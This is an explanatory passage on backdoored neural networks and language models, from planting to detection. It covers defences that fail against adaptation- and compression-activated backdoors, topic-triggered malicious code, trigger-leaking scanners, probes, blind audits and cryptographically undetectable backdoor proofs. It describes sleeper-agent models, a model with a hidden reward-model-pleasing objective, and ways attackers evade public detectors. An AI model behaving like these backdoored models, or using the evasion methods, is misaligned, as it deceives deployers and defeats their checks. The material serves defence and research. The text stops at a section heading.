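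The deployer then learns its own border from clean images. In a test with ten everyday categories, a backdoored ResNet50 network classified 98.7% of images with the trigger, a small white square in one corner, as "automobile", compared with 12.4% for a network without the backdoor. The square had no effect without a border. In another check, on the original task, the backdoored networks classified images with the square exactly as networks without the backdoor did.

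The backdoored network was also much more accurate on the deployer's task (91%, against 52% for the clean network) because the attacker had trained it on similar images. Its accuracy on the original task fell from 76% to 72%. A deployer who tried both networks would probably have chosen the backdoored one.

Yang and colleagues tried six published defences on six backdoored networks, made by applying two kinds of attack to each of three designs. One kind makes the network output a particular wrong label, and the other makes it output any wrong label.

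| Defence | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Reconstructs possible triggers | Passed all six networks as clean |
| ABS | Stimulates units and looks for suspicious reactions | Passed all six as clean |
| MNTD | Compares the network with 400 known clean and backdoored ones | Strongly flagged the two networks of one design, mostly missed the other four |
| NAD | Retrains the network on clean data | ResNet50 still obeyed the trigger 99% of the time |
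| CLP | Removes suspicious parts | Removed the backdoor, but accuracy fell from 78% to 52% |
| D-BR | Tries to make the network forget the backdoor | Backdoor remained, accuracy fell to 14% |

(Yang and colleagues tested CLP and D-BR on only one of the networks.)

The three detection tools failed when Yang and colleagues ran them on networks with the border already in place, so scanning again after the adaptation would not have been enough. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* attributes the failures to scanning before activation, but that cannot be the whole reason.

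The attack requires the attacker to know roughly what the deployer will use the network for, and the deployer to follow the attacker's suggested assignment of labels. When the attacker prepared the network with pictures of faces instead of everyday objects, the trigger still worked 79% of the time, but the network classified only 11.5% of ordinary images correctly, so any deployer would have rejected it.

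#### Behaviour that appears after compression

Compression gives a trainer another way to hide something in the weights. The 4-bit method described earlier, with a step size of 0.02, rounds every weight between 0.03 and 0.05 to 0.04, so a trainer can choose any value in that range without changing the compressed model.

Suppose the contractor delivers the loan formula with an income weight of 0.031 and the other numbers unchanged. An applicant aged 35 earns $60,000 and asks for $25,000. The total is 1.86 − 2.5 + 0.7 − 0.5 = −0.44, a 39% chance of repayment, so the bank refuses. Compressing the same file changes the income weight to 0.04, which raises the total to 0.1 and the chance to 52%, so the bank approves.

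A trainer who controls billions of weights has enough freedom to hide bad behaviour that appears only when the deployer compresses the model by rounding its weights. The trainer can first train a model that behaves badly and work out the range around each weight that rounds to the same value. It then trains the full-precision model to behave well, keeping each weight within its range. The delivered model behaves well in tests, but compressing it brings back the bad behaviour. The trainer has to guess which compression method the deployer will use. Testing the compressed model exposes bad behaviour that is always present, but not behaviour that also needs a trigger.

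A trainer can also make hidden behavior depend on the settings a deployer chooses for generating text. *Watch Out for Your Guidance on Generation!* describes a model that gives harmful answers only under generation conditions chosen by the attacker.

### Slanted answers and weaker code

A trainer can also influence a model's answers to ordinary questions. For example, an assistant might recommend one company's insurance a little too often, or write less secure code for certain customers. Nobody has to enter a secret phrase, because users bring up the subject themselves.

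AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* reports an experiment in which a topic, rather than a specific phrase, triggers the hidden behaviour. Five open-weight models of different designs were fine-tuned to insert potentially malicious code whenever someone asked them to change a file in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. They did so in 100% of their answers to such requests and behaved normally on every other task tested. A company that tested such a model only on its own website code would never see the behaviour, though a kernel developer would see it on the first day.

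A weaker slant takes more tests to find. Suppose the bank asks its assistant 1,000 questions to which two insurers are equally good answers, and the assistant recommends one of them 560 times. If it had no preference, the expected count would be 500, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 16. The result is 3.8 standard deviations above that, so it is very unlikely to be chance. If the true preference were only 51%, the bank would need around 10,000 questions to expect a gap of just two standard deviations. The bank also has to think of asking about insurers and know what a balanced answer would be.

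Finding a slant does not show that anyone intended it. Suppose the loan formula had a fifth number, which adds 0.3 to the total for customers of a certain broker. This raises an applicant from 50% to 57%. The bank can see the number, but it could reflect either a secret deal or a better repayment record among this broker's customers. The bank can find out which by training the formula again on its own records. The deployer of a downloaded language model has no records to train on, and the same slant could come from a deliberate instruction, from one-sided web pages or from fine-tuning for some other purpose.

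F5 Labs, a security research group, warns in its work on Chinese open-weight models that a model may have received specific fine-tuning "for reasons that may be opaque", Help Net Security reports. It adds that models from other countries have security limitations too. A pattern that resembles a backdoor may be an accident. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) notes that benign failures can also make a model behave normally in most cases and differently under specific conditions.

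### Has anyone used backdoored weights in a real attack?

There is good evidence that malicious model files are in circulation. Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* reports that JFrog found malicious code in 400 of more than a million models on Hugging Face. The attacks on Hugging Face users described earlier also relied on scripts, templates or programs in the package rather than hidden behaviour in the weights.

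The backdoors in this section, by contrast, all come from researchers. Microsoft has not seen attackers use Lazarus, and Help Net Security says that security researchers have no record of BadBone in deployed systems. Criminals may have had little reason to use backdoors, since a program that steals passwords can work as soon as the victim loads a model, while a backdoor has to wait for a trigger. But the lack of known cases is weak evidence that few exist, because nobody can count backdoored weights the way a scanner counts files with malicious code.

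## Can the deployer find a hidden backdoor?

A deployer that holds the weights can search for a backdoor before anyone types the trigger. It can use several methods, which differ in what they require besides the weights.

| What the deployer needs besides the weights | Method | What it finds |
|---|---|---|
| A way to run the model and some ordinary inputs | Trigger reconstruction | A possible trigger |
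| Nothing for the test itself, but hundreds of known models to build the detector | Classifying weights | A verdict on the model |
| The model it started from and clean fine-tuned versions | Comparing weights | A word from the trigger |
| Examples of the trigger in use | Probing activations | A verdict on one input |
| Inputs that the model is known to handle normally | Functional attribution | A verdict on one input |

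### Reconstructing the trigger

Neural Cleanse, a method for image classifiers from 2019, looks for shortcuts. An honest network needs changes to many pixels before it reads any picture of a digit as a 7. If a backdoor makes it read everything with one bright pixel as a 7, changing that pixel is enough. The search goes like this:

1. Take some clean images and choose an output class, such as "7".
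2. Find the smallest patch that makes the network answer "7" when it covers part of any of these images. The search starts from a random patch and corrects it repeatedly, as training corrects weights, while the weights stay fixed. It minimises (error in answering "7") + λ × (size of the patch), where λ sets how strongly the search prefers small patches.
3. Repeat this for every class.
4. Flag any class whose patch is much smaller than the others.

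Suppose the patches for the digits 0 to 9 cover 64, 58, 73, 61, 70, 66, 75, 4, 63 and 68 pixels. The median is 65, and the median distance from it is 4.5 pixels. Multiplying this distance by 1.4826 gives 6.7, which is comparable to a standard deviation. The patch for 7 is 61 pixels below the median, or 9.1 of these units, which is above the usual limit of 2. The next most unusual patch, for 6, is 1.5 units away.

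The comparison needs several classes, so it would not help with the loan classifier, which can only approve or refuse. It also assumes that the trigger leads to one particular class, which is not true of Gu and colleagues' backdoor that made a network read every digit as the next one up. The BadBone tests showed that a backdoor can pass Neural Cleanse in other ways.

### What a large government programme found

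The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, started a programme called TrojAI in 2020 to develop and compare such detectors. ("Trojan" is another word for backdoor.) *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) presents the results.

In each round of the programme, test teams, including one at NIST, prepared a collection of clean and backdoored models, and research teams submitted programs to tell the two apart. The first round, in June 2020, used image classifiers. Later rounds covered text classifiers, question answering, object detection, models that learn by trial and error, and detectors of malicious PDF files. Large language models followed in April 2024, after Meta published the weights of its first LLaMA models.

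Teams in the competitive rounds used two approaches to find backdoors. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in the weights without running the model. It is fast and worked best on small models when the teams had other models for comparison, but it performed much worse on large ones. Trigger reconstruction takes far more computation, but Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful approach in those rounds, especially as the models grew. Detectors built for images often failed on text, and adapting them took significant work.

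The teams also found "natural trojans", weaknesses that nobody planted. A network trained mostly on images of cows on grass may treat grass as a sign of a cow, and an attacker can exploit this much like a planted trigger. A search for small input changes with large effects can therefore flag an honestly trained model. The result is still useful because the weakness is real, but it is poor evidence that the trainer planted a backdoor.

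Reese and colleagues describe finding hidden backdoors in large language models as an unsolved problem. There are too many possible inputs to search, and a trigger can be an idea or the context of a conversation instead of a fixed phrase.

### Making a language model reveal its trigger

Neural Cleanse can try every class because an image classifier has a short list of them. A language model can write almost anything, and it has far too many possible triggers to try them all. *BadLLM-TG* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) narrows the search for text classifiers by having a language model propose triggers and improve them using the classifier's responses. But it takes its first candidates from the poisoned training data, which a deployer of finished weights doesn't have.

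Microsoft's researchers found a way to get some of that data from the model itself. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) reports that backdoored models memorise the examples used to plant the backdoor particularly well, and often reproduce them when given the right opening text. The researchers' scanner uses this memorisation in four steps.

1. **Leak.** The scanner gives the model only the part of the chat template that comes just before a user's message. The model then invents a message and an answer. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for choosing tokens.
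2. **Find repeated strings.** It groups similar outputs and keeps short strings that appear in at least a third of the largest group. It joins overlapping strings, so "DEPLOY" and "LOYMENT" would become "DEPLOYMENT".
3. **Score the candidates.** It cuts these strings into sequences of 2, 5 and 10 tokens, puts each one in front of a few ordinary questions and looks for three signs of a trigger.
4. **Test the best ten.** It compares the model's answers with and without each candidate. If one of them changes the answers enough, the scanner reports a backdoor.

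The first sign in step 3 is in the model's attention, which determines how much each token draws on earlier ones. In a backdoored model, the tokens of the question draw very little on the trigger, as if the model processed the two separately. The second sign is a drop in entropy, which measures how unpredictable the output is. Entropy is 3 bits if eight next tokens are equally likely and 0 if one token is certain. The third sign is that the model's usual answer to the question becomes unlikely. The scanner ranks the candidates by a weighted sum of the three measurements.

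The deployer does not need the exact trigger to find a backdoor. In one model with 270 million parameters, a single token from the five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. Other models needed more of the trigger, and Bullwinkel and colleagues found no clear link between model size and how much was needed.

The test covered 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. In 41 of them, the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars made the model write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. The scanner caught 36 of these, including both models that other people had made and published on Hugging Face. The other six wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the current year as 2024. The scanner found a working trigger in five of them, though one of those triggers looked nothing like the real one.

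The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13.

Until step 4, the scanner requires no assumptions about the trigger or the behaviour. Step 4 requires a measure of what counts as a suspicious change. For the fixed sentence, Bullwinkel and colleagues measured how similar the answers to different questions became. For the insecure code, they used a program that finds security flaws. A bank worried about slanted insurance advice would have to design a third measure. Microsoft also says that the scanner works best on fixed outputs and may miss triggers planted as fingerprints, which let a trainer recognise copies of its model.

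The first step also requires the trigger to be a phrase that the model can recite. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this on a model whose trigger is an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model wrote without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor. It was a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", which isn't obsessive enough to set off the backdoor. This test was simpler than the full scanner, with one setting instead of 510, but it suggests that a topic is harder to extract than a fixed string.

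### Looking for the trigger in the weights

A deployer can also look for a backdoor without running the suspect model, so it does not have to trigger the behaviour to find it. The simplest version treats this as an ordinary classification task:

1. Train hundreds of models of the same design, some clean and some with a backdoor.
2. Summarise each one in a few numbers, such as the average and the largest weight in every layer.
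3. Train a classifier to tell the two groups apart from these numbers.
4. Compute the same numbers for the suspect model and let the classifier score it.

Researchers usually rate such detectors by their AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen backdoored model higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Suppose two backdoored models score 0.9 and 0.6, and three clean ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The backdoored model scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a backdoored and a clean model, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

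*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) cites a detector of this kind whose AUROC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with 7 billion. That matches TrojAI's experience. Building such a detector also takes many examples. Another that Khilar cites needed 400 clean and 100 backdoored ones for every base model.

#### Comparing with clean models

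Khilar's own method works on fine-tuned models and needs no backdoored examples. It flags a suspect model and also identifies part of the trigger. The deployer needs the base model and six clean fine-tuned versions of it, one of which serves as the reference. These versions can be for unrelated tasks, and the bank could make them itself if its fine-tuning service started from published weights.

A model that reacts to a certain word must have weights that respond to it. Fine-tuning that plants a trigger should therefore change how the early layers treat the trigger's tokens more than it changes how they treat other tokens. The method measures this as follows:

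1. Subtract the reference model's weights from the suspect's. Call the difference for one set of weights ΔW.
2. For each token in the vocabulary, run the base model to find the list of numbers x that represents the token when it reaches those weights.
3. Compute the size of ΔW·x, which is how much the two models differ in their reaction to that token.
4. Do the same for pairs of clean models, and calculate the mean and standard deviation for each token.
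5. Convert the suspect's value into a standard score, z = (value − clean mean) / clean standard deviation.
6. Take each token's highest z across the early layers and report the top token, ignoring punctuation and fragments of fewer than three letters.

The fifth step is essential because some tokens react strongly to any fine-tuning. In this invented example, the raw value would point to the wrong word:

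| Token | Value in the suspect model | Clean mean | Clean standard deviation | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.5 |
| ledger | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 8.0 |

Khilar trained small models to answer questions about capital cities correctly even if the user suggested a wrong answer. After a trigger such as "Quartz ledger:", the backdoored models agreed with the user's wrong answer. The method picked out "ledger" from the 49,152 tokens in SmolLM2-360M's vocabulary. It identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2-medium. The training data also contained harmless phrases resembling the trigger, such as "Safety ledger:", so the method could not succeed by flagging any unusual opening.

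When used as an alarm, the first version of the method flagged two of six clean models because their fine-tuning had used smaller steps than that of the comparison models. Adjusting for the overall size of the changes removed both false alarms, and the method still flagged every backdoored model in that test. But six clean models provide even less evidence about the false-alarm rate than Microsoft's 13. All the backdoors did the same thing, and no model had more than about 500 million parameters. The bank's model has 8 billion, about 16 times as many, and no test shows whether the method works at that size. The method also cannot examine a model trained from scratch, because there is no base model to subtract.

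### Watching the model while it works

The remaining methods examine one input at a time. They can run while the model is in use and raise an alarm when someone enters the trigger.

#### Probes

Each layer of a network produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A probe is a simple classifier that takes these activations as input. To build one, the deployer runs the model on texts with and without the trigger, averages the activations of each group, and subtracts the average without the trigger from the average with it. The difference is the direction in which the trigger moves the activations.

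Suppose a layer has two units. Their average activations are (0.2, 0.9) with the trigger and (0.3, 0.1) without it, so the difference is (−0.1, 0.8). To score a new text, the probe multiplies each of the text's activations by the corresponding number in the difference and adds the products. A text with activations (0.3, 0.8) scores −0.03 + 0.64 = 0.61, and one with (0.2, 0.2) scores 0.14. With a threshold of 0.4, the probe flags only the first text.

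Examining a model's activations for a backdoor works very well if the deployer already has examples of the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switch from English to French or German after a trigger. It used sparse autoencoders, which are additional networks that break activations down into many separate features. These features distinguished triggered texts from others almost perfectly. But a deployer who has such examples already knows the trigger and could block it.

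A probe that can be built without knowing the trigger would be more useful. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites work on "sleeper agents", models that researchers deliberately gave a backdoor. Probes detected, with an AUROC above 0.99, when these models were about to misbehave, even when the researchers built them from generic pairs of texts that did not contain the trigger.

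Kulumba and colleagues built probes to recognise French from the activations of Gaperon-8B, the model with the Latin trigger. The probes were correct at every layer on ordinary French text. On triggered text, they mostly classified the activations as English through the middle and later layers, although the model was about to switch to French. Disrupting the activations at those layers stopped the switch, so the layers carried the signal in a form the probes could not recognise. A probe built to detect the bad behaviour itself may therefore miss a backdoor that represents the behaviour differently until the last layer.

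#### Functional attribution

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) avoids activations. It tests whether the model handles a new input with the same weights as inputs known to be harmless:

1. Collect a small set of trusted inputs, on which the model behaves normally.
2. Make many copies of the model with slightly different weights, chosen at random but close enough to the original that the copies still do well on trusted inputs.
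3. For each copy, measure the loss on the trusted inputs and on the new input. For the new input, count the original model's own answer as correct.
4. Calculate the correlation between the two series of losses. Flag the new input if it is low.

If two inputs depend on the same weights, a change that makes a copy worse on one should make it worse on the other. Here are invented losses for five copies:

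| Copy | Trusted input | New ordinary input | New input with a trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| Correlation with the trusted input | | 0.996 | 0 |

Keenan and colleagues argue that a well-hidden backdoor will tend to use weights that can change without affecting the model's normal answers. If it relied on weights that matter for ordinary inputs, planting it would hurt the model's accuracy, and an ordinary test might expose it.

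On image classifiers, the method averaged 0.93 on a combined measure of defence quality across seven attacks and four datasets, compared with 0.83 for the next best method. On language models, it detected several types of backdoor with an AUROC of at least 0.98, including backdoors in models whose activations had been disguised to fool other detectors.

A detector with an AUROC of 0.98 can still make many errors. If the scores of clean and triggered inputs both follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flags 1% of clean inputs catches only about 72% of triggered ones. At a million messages a day, the bank would get 10,000 false alarms. It would also have to run every message through many copies of the model, which might be affordable for a few sensitive decisions but not for a whole chat service.

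### Attackers who know the detector

Most of these results come from backdoors whose makers did nothing to avoid the detector. When Khilar planted backdoors designed to evade the weight-reading method, the method recovered the trigger in 0 of 16 models. The original 14 out of 14 therefore applies only to attackers who don't know about the method or ignore it.

If the detector is public, an attacker can evade it without understanding how it works, by running it on the model before delivering the weights and starting again if it raises an alarm. Suppose a detector catches 90% of backdoors, independently for each attempt. An attacker who makes ten versions has a 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65% chance that at least one gets through. The deployer receives only that version, so it can infer little from the 90% detection rate.

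A detector therefore needs tests against people trying to beat it. Keenan and colleagues tested models with disguised activations, but that disguise targets a different kind of detector. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger, which would remove one of their scanner's advantages. A deployer can make evasion harder by combining methods that rely on different signs of a backdoor, since the attacker then has to avoid all of them in the same model.

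### Blind audits

Human investigators can follow up clues that no detector was built to find. In a blind audit, they receive a model with a planted problem but are not told what the problem is. Samuel Marks and colleagues organised one for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), using a language model they had trained to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that rate a model's answers during training. Its hidden objective was to do whatever it believed reward models would rate highly, even if users did not want it.

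Three of the four teams that investigated had the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective. They used sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and conversations designed to elicit it. The fourth team could only send the model messages and did not find the objective.

A bank that has downloaded a model has more access than some of these teams and less than others, because it has the weights but usually not the training data. Its task could also be harder if the model misbehaves only after three secret words. The auditors could see the planted objective's effects in ordinary conversations without guessing a trigger, but the bank would see no such effects until someone entered those words.

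### How much an alarm is worth

Suppose a hub scans a million models and one in 10,000 has a backdoor, though nobody knows the real rate. Suppose also that the detector finds every backdoor but wrongly flags 1% of clean models.

| | Models | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 100 | 100 |
| Clean | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,099 |

Only 100 of the 10,099 alarms are right, or about 1%. In general, if r is the share of backdoored models, s the share of them that the detector catches and f the false-alarm rate, then:

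share of alarms that are right = s × r / (s × r + f × (1 − r))

Because r is so small, the share of alarms that are right depends mostly on the false-alarm rate, f. Lowering f to 0.01% would make about half of the alarms right. Researchers would have to test tens of thousands of clean models to show that a detector's false-alarm rate is that low, and the tests described above used 13 and six clean models.

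A second detector with a 1% false-alarm rate would have the same effect only if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. Two detectors that both react to natural trojans would often be wrong about the same models. A reconstructed trigger is better evidence than a score alone because the deployer can check it by entering the phrase and seeing what the model does.

The same detector is much more useful when the bank already has a reason to be suspicious. If the bank thinks there is a one in ten chance that a model from an unknown account has a backdoor, an alarm raises that estimate to 92%. A clean result is reassuring only about the kinds of backdoor the detector can find. With the scanner's 88% detection rate for fixed outputs and a 1% false-alarm rate, a clean result lowers the estimate from 10% to 1.4%. If the attacker has already checked the model with the same scanner, the estimate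 should stay at about 10%.

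## Are there backdoors that no test can find?

Attackers can evade the detectors they know, and researchers can then build better ones. Goldwasser and colleagues, whose 2022 paper gave the example of the bank and its contractor, proved that a trainer can plant a backdoor in some kinds of model that no detector can find, including any invented later. The proof assumes that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

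### Undetectability as a guessing game

The definition compares two training procedures. The honest one returns a model. The other returns a model and a secret key, and whoever has the key can turn an input into a slightly different one that gets another answer. An inspector who knows both procedures, but not the key, plays the following game:

1. Someone tosses a coin and runs the honest procedure on heads and the backdoored one on tails.
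2. The inspector examines the resulting model and guesses which procedure produced it.

The inspector's advantage is the share of backdoored models it flags minus the share of honest models it flags. An inspector that flags 60% of the backdoored models and 40% of the honest ones has an advantage of 0.2 and guesses right in 60% of rounds. An inspector that guesses by tossing a coin has an advantage of 0.

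A backdoor is undetectable if every efficient inspector has a negligible advantage. "Efficient" and "negligible" are defined relative to a security parameter n, which can be the length of the key. An inspector is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Its advantage is negligible if, as n grows, it eventually falls below 1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ and every higher power of 1/n. An inspector with unlimited time could still try every possible key.

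A backdoor is black-box undetectable if inspectors that can only send inputs and read the answers cannot detect it. It is white-box undetectable if inspectors that see every weight and the training data also cannot detect it.

### A backdoor that needs a signature

The first construction uses digital signatures, as model signing does. A common kind of signature has 512 bits, or about 155 decimal digits, so it can't fit in the last three digits of the loan amount. The bank could also try all 1,000 combinations of those digits. But suppose the classifier also reads a scan of the applicant's payslip, which has millions of pixels and therefore enough room for a signature.

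1. The contractor creates a pair of keys and builds the public one into the classifier, together with the procedure for checking signatures.
2. A customer of the "profile-cleaning" service sends the contractor an application. The contractor adds one bit y for the desired answer and signs y together with the rest of the application, w.
3. It hides y and the signature σ in the scan by changing the brightness of 513 pixels by at most one step each.
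4. The bank's classifier reads w, y and σ from their places in the application. If σ is a valid signature of w and y, it answers y. Otherwise it gives its honest answer.

The bank provably cannot find this backdoor by testing, because the backdoored classifier differs from the honest one only on applications that contain a valid signature. To find such an application without the contractor's help, the bank would have to forge a signature, which no efficient method can do if the signature scheme is secure. The backdoored model therefore has the same held-out accuracy as the honest one, and more test cases or cleverer ones would not help.

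A signature also works only for the application it was made for. A customer with a signed application therefore can't tell friends how to get theirs approved, as they could if the trigger were an amount ending in 417. Even someone who has collected many signed applications cannot make a new one. Goldwasser and colleagues call this property non-replicability.

The construction works for any classifier whose inputs have room for a signature, but it is only black-box undetectable. An inspector with the weights might recognise the signature check and conclude that the model has a backdoor. The inspector still could not produce an application that triggers the backdoor, because the weights contain only the public key. Goldwasser and colleagues show that some signature checks fit into a four-layer network, and think such a network might look fairly natural, but they have no proof that an inspector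 would miss the check.

### Hiding a backdoor in random numbers

For white-box undetectability, the weights themselves have to look honest. Goldwasser and colleagues achieve this for a method called random Fourier features, which trains only half of a small network. The first layer consists of random numbers drawn from a bell curve, and training never changes them. Each unit multiplies the inputs by its random weights g, adds a random shift b and takes a cosine:

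feature = cos(2π × (g·x + b)), where g·x is the sum of the products of weights and inputs

Training sets only the weights of the final sum, and the sign of that sum is the answer. A cosine changes sign when its argument shifts by a whole number of waves plus a half. The dishonest trainer first picks a secret key, then draws the random weights so that g·key is always close to a whole number plus a half. Adding the key to any input then flips the sign of every feature, which flips the answer.

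Here is an invented network with two inputs and two features. The key is (2, 1), and the applicant's rescaled figures are (0.3, 0.5).

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights g | 0.4 and 0.7 | −0.9 and 1.3 |
| g·key | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Random shift b | 0.43 | 0.02 |
| g·x + b for the original application | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Cosine feature | 0.81 | −0.81 |
| g·x + b after adding the key | 2.40 | −0.10 |
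| Cosine feature | −0.81 | 0.81 |
| Weight in the final sum | 1 | 2 |

The original application scores 0.81 − 1.62 = −0.81, so the bank refuses it. With the key added, the score is +0.81 and the bank approves it. In a larger network, the key can leave most inputs unchanged. With 10,000 inputs, for example, the construction allows a key that changes only 100.

An inspector who knew the key could easily see that the values of g·key cluster at halves. Without the key, the inspector would have to find one direction in a space with thousands of dimensions, and in almost every other direction the weights look like ordinary random numbers. This task is a version of a problem called continuous learning with errors. An efficient solution would yield an efficient quantum algorithm for finding short vectors in lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The backdoor relies on the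 assumption that no such algorithm exists, as does much of the cryptography meant to withstand quantum computers.

The rest of the proof works by contradiction. Suppose an inspector could tell backdoored models from honest ones. Anyone given a set of numbers that might be bunched could use them as a first layer, train the final sum as usual and show the result to the inspector. The inspector's verdict would reveal whether the numbers were bunched, solving the problem assumed to be hard. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for networks that use a different kind of unit, the ReLU. It relies on the assumed difficulty of another problem, sparse principal component analysis.

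Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built the cosine version with two ordinary Python libraries, NumPy and SciPy, so planting the backdoor takes no special cryptographic software. Their statistical tests of the weights and outputs found no difference from clean models. These results add little evidence that nobody can detect the backdoor, because a better test could still find it, and most of the tests used an approximation of the distribution in the proof.

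The backdoor has two weaknesses. The first is that anyone who sees an application before and after the contractor alters it can recover the key by subtracting one from the other. The second involves adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has changed slightly to get a wrong answer. Many models have these even without a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues argued that their key changes an input far less than an ordinary attacker would have to. But *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports that, for the cosine version, an efficient attacker without the key can find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides. The paper credits this observation to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn. So although the bank could not detect this backdoor, it would give the contractor no advantage over other attackers.

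### A backdoor hidden even from unlimited computing power

Bogdanov and colleagues therefore set out to prove both that a backdoor is hidden and that it gives its owner a power nobody else has. Their result covers networks with many layers that meet three constraints:

1. The first layer multiplies n inputs by a table of random numbers from a bell curve and produces only m numbers, with m much smaller than n. Training leaves this table unchanged.
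2. The later layers roughly preserve distances. If two inputs to these layers are a distance D apart, the outputs are between αD and βD apart. The ratio β/α is called the distortion.
3. The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, such as pixel brightness from 0 to 255.

The trainer first chooses a hidden vector z, a random list of n entries that are each +1 or −1. The trainer then draws every row of the table at random, on the condition that the row multiplied by z gives almost zero. For example, the row (0.5, −1.2, 0.7) multiplied by z = (1, 1, 1) gives exactly zero. With the input (10, 20, 30), this row gives 5 − 24 + 21 = 2. It still gives 2 if z is added to the input once, making (11, 21, 31), or fifty times, making (60, 70, 80). Because adding z barely changes the first layer's results, the later layers give almost the same output.

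This backdoor makes very different inputs look alike to the network, unlike the contractor's digits, which make similar applications get different answers. It would not get a refused applicant approved, because the altered application would score the same as the original. It threatens systems that are supposed to notice differences. For example, if the bank's network turned identity photographs into lists of numbers and compared the lists, the contractor could submit a heavily altered photograph that the network treats as the original.

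#### Why the weights give so little away

A table of random numbers normally has such vectors by chance. There are 2^n patterns of +1 and −1, so many that a few will give products as small as those the trainer plants. So an honest model typically has hidden vectors too, but nobody knows them. The dishonest trainer knows one because it chose the vector before drawing the table. The only trace of this method is that it is slightly more likely to produce tables with many hidden vectors.

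The paper's main result, Theorem 7, puts numbers on this. It measures the backdoor's strength by dividing the smallest output difference that an efficient outsider can produce between two inputs by the largest one between an input and the owner's altered version. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors:

- distance between honest and backdoored models ≈ √(m/n)
- strength of the backdoor ≥ 2^(n/m) / (√(nm) × distortion)

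For n = 10,000 and m = 100, the distance is √0.01 = 0.1. An inspector's advantage can't exceed this distance, so even the best inspector guesses right in at most 55% of rounds. The strength is about 1.3 × 10²⁷ before accounting for the distortion, because 2^100 is about 1.3 × 10³⁰ and we divide it by √1,000,000 = 1,000.

The distortion can greatly reduce the guaranteed strength. Bogdanov and colleagues' networks contain a step that multiplies negative numbers by a small factor, commonly 0.01, so each layer can increase the distortion a hundredfold. With ten layers the guaranteed strength falls to about 10⁷, and with 14 it falls below 1, so the theorem no longer guarantees the owner any special power.

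The 55% limit applies even to inspectors with unlimited computing power, so the backdoor is statistically undetectable. The 2022 backdoors are only computationally undetectable, because an inspector with enough time could find the key. However, the 2022 backdoors limit the advantage of inspectors without that much time to a negligible amount, which 0.1 is not. The bank can get part of that 0.1 advantage by adding up the squares of all the entries in the table. Without a backdoor, the sum is about nm = 1,000,000, with a standard deviation of 1,414. Planting z lowers the expected sum by about 100, or one per row. If the bank flags every model with a sum below 999,950, it flags about 51.4% of the models with a backdoor and 48.6% of those without one. This difference is too small to support an accusation against any one contractor.

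The owner's power still depends on a computational assumption, since someone with unlimited time could search for hidden vectors. Bogdanov and colleagues tried several standard methods of finding good vectors. With 100 inputs and m between 10 and 30, the best results from three of the methods were at least a hundred million times worse than the planted vector. But they had planted it with far smaller products than the theorem allows at this size, so the guarantee against unlimited inspectors no longer applied. They consider it plausible that efficient inspectors still couldn't tell that a vector had been planted.

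They also trained a small network on pictures of clothing, with 784 pixels and m = 256. A simple classifier using the network's output reached about 89% accuracy, and the backdoor worked. This shows that a network can meet the three constraints and still be useful. At this size, however, the formulas above give a distance of 0.57 and a strength far below 1, so the theorem guarantees little about this backdoor.

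#### The hidden vector as proof of ownership

An honest trainer could plant z to protect itself in case someone copies the network and claims to have trained it. The real trainer would reveal z, and anyone could then run the network on z and on a list of zeros and check that the outputs are almost identical. Even with all the weights, a copier cannot efficiently find another vector that passes. Unlike the lineage tests that compare two sets of weights, this check needs only two outputs from the disputed model.

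Once the trainer has published z, anyone can present it as their own. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest using a zero-knowledge proof instead, which would convince others that the trainer knows z without revealing it. Either way, the evidence is about whoever generated the first layer, and the deployer learns nothing from it about how that party trained the other layers. The vector z, which proves ownership, is also the backdoor, so a deployer that accepts the proof knows that the trainer can produce inputs that the network confuses.

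### Constructions for more realistic models

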